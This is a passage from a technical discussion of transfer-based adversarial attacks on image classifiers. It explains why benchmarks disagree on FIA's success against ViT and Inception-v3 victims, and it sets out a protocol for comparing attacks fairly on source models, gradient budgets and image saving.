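Zhao and colleagues compared FIA on an ordinary ResNet-50 with RFA, which runs a plain attack on a weakly robust ResNet-50. At a budget of 16/255, the two performed almost equally well, with average success rates of 86.2% for FIA and 87.0% for RFA across the three CNNs and the ViT. At 8/255, FIA fell to 63.1% and RFA to 73.6%. On the ViT alone, RFA's lead grew from about 1 percentage point at 16/255 to 15 at 8/255.

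The intermediate-layer attack and the retrained substitute would therefore appear equal if compared only at 16/255, but the substitute would appear clearly better at 8/255. TA-Bench results with I-FGSM at 8/255 fit this pattern, with RFA 21 points ahead of FIA. With the strong back-end, FIA is instead about 5 points ahead.

### Why FIA's scores on a ViT disagree

Zhao and colleagues report that FIA fooled a ViT 61.8% of the time, while Wang and colleagues report 12.6%, although both used a ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255. The ranking also differs, with FIA 30 points ahead of MI-FGSM in the first benchmark and 2 points behind it in the second.

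The table compares percentage success rates on the two victim models that the benchmarks share by name. It includes two attacks that do not take their gradients from an ordinary ResNet-50. DSM trains a substitute model on the full outputs of another network, using images with patches pasted in from other images. CDA trains a generator that produces adversarial images in one pass.

| Attack | ViT: Zhao and colleagues | ViT: Wang and colleagues | Inception-v3: Zhao and colleagues | Inception-v3: Wang and colleagues |
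|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD or I-FGSM | 21.2 | 7.5 | 43.6 | 17.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 31.4 | 14.5 | 55.8 | 37.4 |
| Random resizing and padding | 36.9 | 27.5 | 69.8 | 57.1 |
| ILA | 38.3 | 12.8 | 72.3 | 33.4 |
| NAA | 55.0 | 19.5 | 85.0 | 38.2 |
| FIA | 61.8 | 12.6 | 88.4 | 40.2 |
| DSM | 27.3 | 28.4 | 57.3 | 74.9 |
| CDA | 82.1 | 38.3 | 97.8 | 95.9 |

Chance cannot explain a gap of 49 points. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images each, and the standard deviation of an attack's success rate never exceeded 1.3 points. The sampling error on a rate of 12.6% with 1,000 images is about 1 point. Errors on unaltered images also matter little, since the ViT in the first benchmark classified 94.7% of them correctly.

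FIA ran for 50 steps in the first benchmark and ten in the second, so it may not have converged in the second. But MI-FGSM ran for ten steps in both, and its success on the ViT still differed by a factor of two between them. FIA also ran for ten steps in its original experiments, where it beat MI-FGSM by 23 points on ordinary CNNs with a ResNet-152 as the source. The shorter run probably reduced FIA's success in the second benchmark, but it cannot explain the whole difference between the benchmarks.

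**Pretrained weights.** Torchvision now distributes ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, and Wang and colleagues recommend these newer weights because the networks are more robust. If Zhao and colleagues used the older weights, the two benchmarks attacked different source models under the same name. The Inception-v3 results fit this explanation. All six attacks that use an ordinary ResNet-50 score 13 to 48 points lower in the second benchmark, while CDA and DSM, which don't use one, score about the same and higher, respectively. The source network is therefore a likely reason for the generally lower scores, but it is still a conjecture that the two benchmarks used different weights.

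Newer weights do not explain why FIA fell behind MI-FGSM. In the same benchmark, RPA, which differs from FIA mainly in the shape of its masks, fooled the ViT 35.9% of the time, and BFA, which builds on FIA's objective, reached 52.7%. FIA also trailed MI-FGSM in an earlier set of results from *TransferAttack* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the code library behind the benchmark, with a ResNet-18 as the source model. There, FIA fooled the ViT 10.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for MI-FGSM, and trailed it by 9 to 12 points on all three CNN victims.

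The victim called "ViT" may have been trained differently in the two benchmarks. CDA's success drops by 44 points on the ViT but by only 2 on Inception-v3, which suggests that the second benchmark's ViT is harder to fool. DSM's results suggest otherwise, since its success on the ViT is almost the same in both benchmarks. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the benchmarks may also have used different versions of the generator and the substitute.

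Zhao and colleagues attacked the middle block of the ResNet-50, the layer that had transferred best in their tests. Wang and colleagues leave such settings to their code. In their tests, FIA does worse than MI-FGSM with two different source networks, most likely because of an unsuitable layer or some other setting specific to FIA, though this too is a conjecture. If RPA attacked the same layer as FIA, the way FIA masks pixels would be a more likely explanation.

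Rerunning FIA with two sets of ResNet-50 weights, two step counts and four blocks, all against the same victims, would separate most of these causes in 16 runs. Until then, FIA's low score is weak evidence against the attack, because TA-Bench also found it effective with a plain back-end. The low score also makes FIA too easy a baseline. A new attack could beat it by 20 points on the ViT in the second benchmark and still be far weaker than FIA was in the first.

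### A fair test of the two baselines

A test under the same conditions should give every attack access to the same pool of source models. If the pool has four models, the ensemble attack uses all four together, while the intermediate-layer attack runs on each one separately and is scored by the mean of those runs. Reporting only the result from its best source model would assume that the attacker already knows which model transfers best. A further run can apply the intermediate-layer objective to all four models at once, to test whether combining the two methods improves transfer over either one alone.

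Each attack should also compute the same number of gradients per image. Four-model averaging with ten steps uses 40, which happens to match FIA's usual settings:

| Attack | Source models | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | one | 4 altered copies × 10 steps = 40 |
| Averaging | four | 4 models × 10 steps = 40 |
| FIA | one | 30 for the weights + 10 steps = 40 |
| Retrained substitute | one | 4 altered copies × 10 steps = 40, plus training |

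The ordinary attack in the first row is the control. If averaging does no better than using four altered copies on one network, its benefit comes from the extra gradients. The number of gradients measures computation only approximately, because a gradient takes more computation on a large network than on a small one, and FIA's ten attack steps do not run through the layers after the chosen one. Papers should therefore also report running time and any computation used for training.

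Comparing attacks at a single total number of gradients can also favour those that converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps, which shows whether an attack has not yet converged or has started to overfit. Plotting success against the number of gradients would also show this, and would keep the comparison of compute fair.

The test should run twice, with all the attacks sharing a plain back-end the first time and a strong one the second. The plain run shows whether an idea works at all, and the strong run shows whether it adds anything to random transformations that take little compute. If the attacks rank differently in the two runs, the strong run better indicates what a capable attacker would gain.

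The researchers should choose the layer, the step size and similar settings without using the final victim models. They can make adversarial images on one model in the pool, test them on the other three, and keep the settings that transfer best. The paper should state the chosen layer and the exact pretrained weights, since these two details would have narrowed down the disagreement over FIA.

The victims should come from architecture families that are missing from the pool. If the pool contains a VGG-16, for example, a VGG-19 victim does not test transfer to a new architecture. Brau and colleagues criticize earlier tests of ensemble attacks for ignoring how the choice of source models affects transfer. If the pool mixes CNNs and transformers, the victims need to include other families of both. Means for CNNs, transformers and defences should be reported separately, because a combined mean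 depends on how many of each the researchers happened to include.

The mean success rate should exclude every model that any of the attacks used as a source. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, this rule removes all four CNNs from any comparison between averaging and P2FA. The test should use only images that every victim classifies correctly when clean. Otherwise, the paper should report each victim's clean error rate beside the attack's success rate against it.

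Finally, the researchers should save the adversarial images as image files and reload them before testing. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test floating-point images instead. An image file stores only whole brightness levels, so a change of 3.2 levels becomes 3. With steps of 1/255, as in TA-Bench, an attack that starts from an 8-bit image produces only whole levels, so saving the result in a lossless format such as PNG changes nothing. Steps of 1.6/255 usually need rounding, which changes a pixel by at most half a level. JPEG compression can alter the perturbation much more.

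Each victim should then resize and crop the reloaded image as it would any other input. In TA-Bench, this step raised average victim accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%. Some papers report smaller differences between attacks as improvements.
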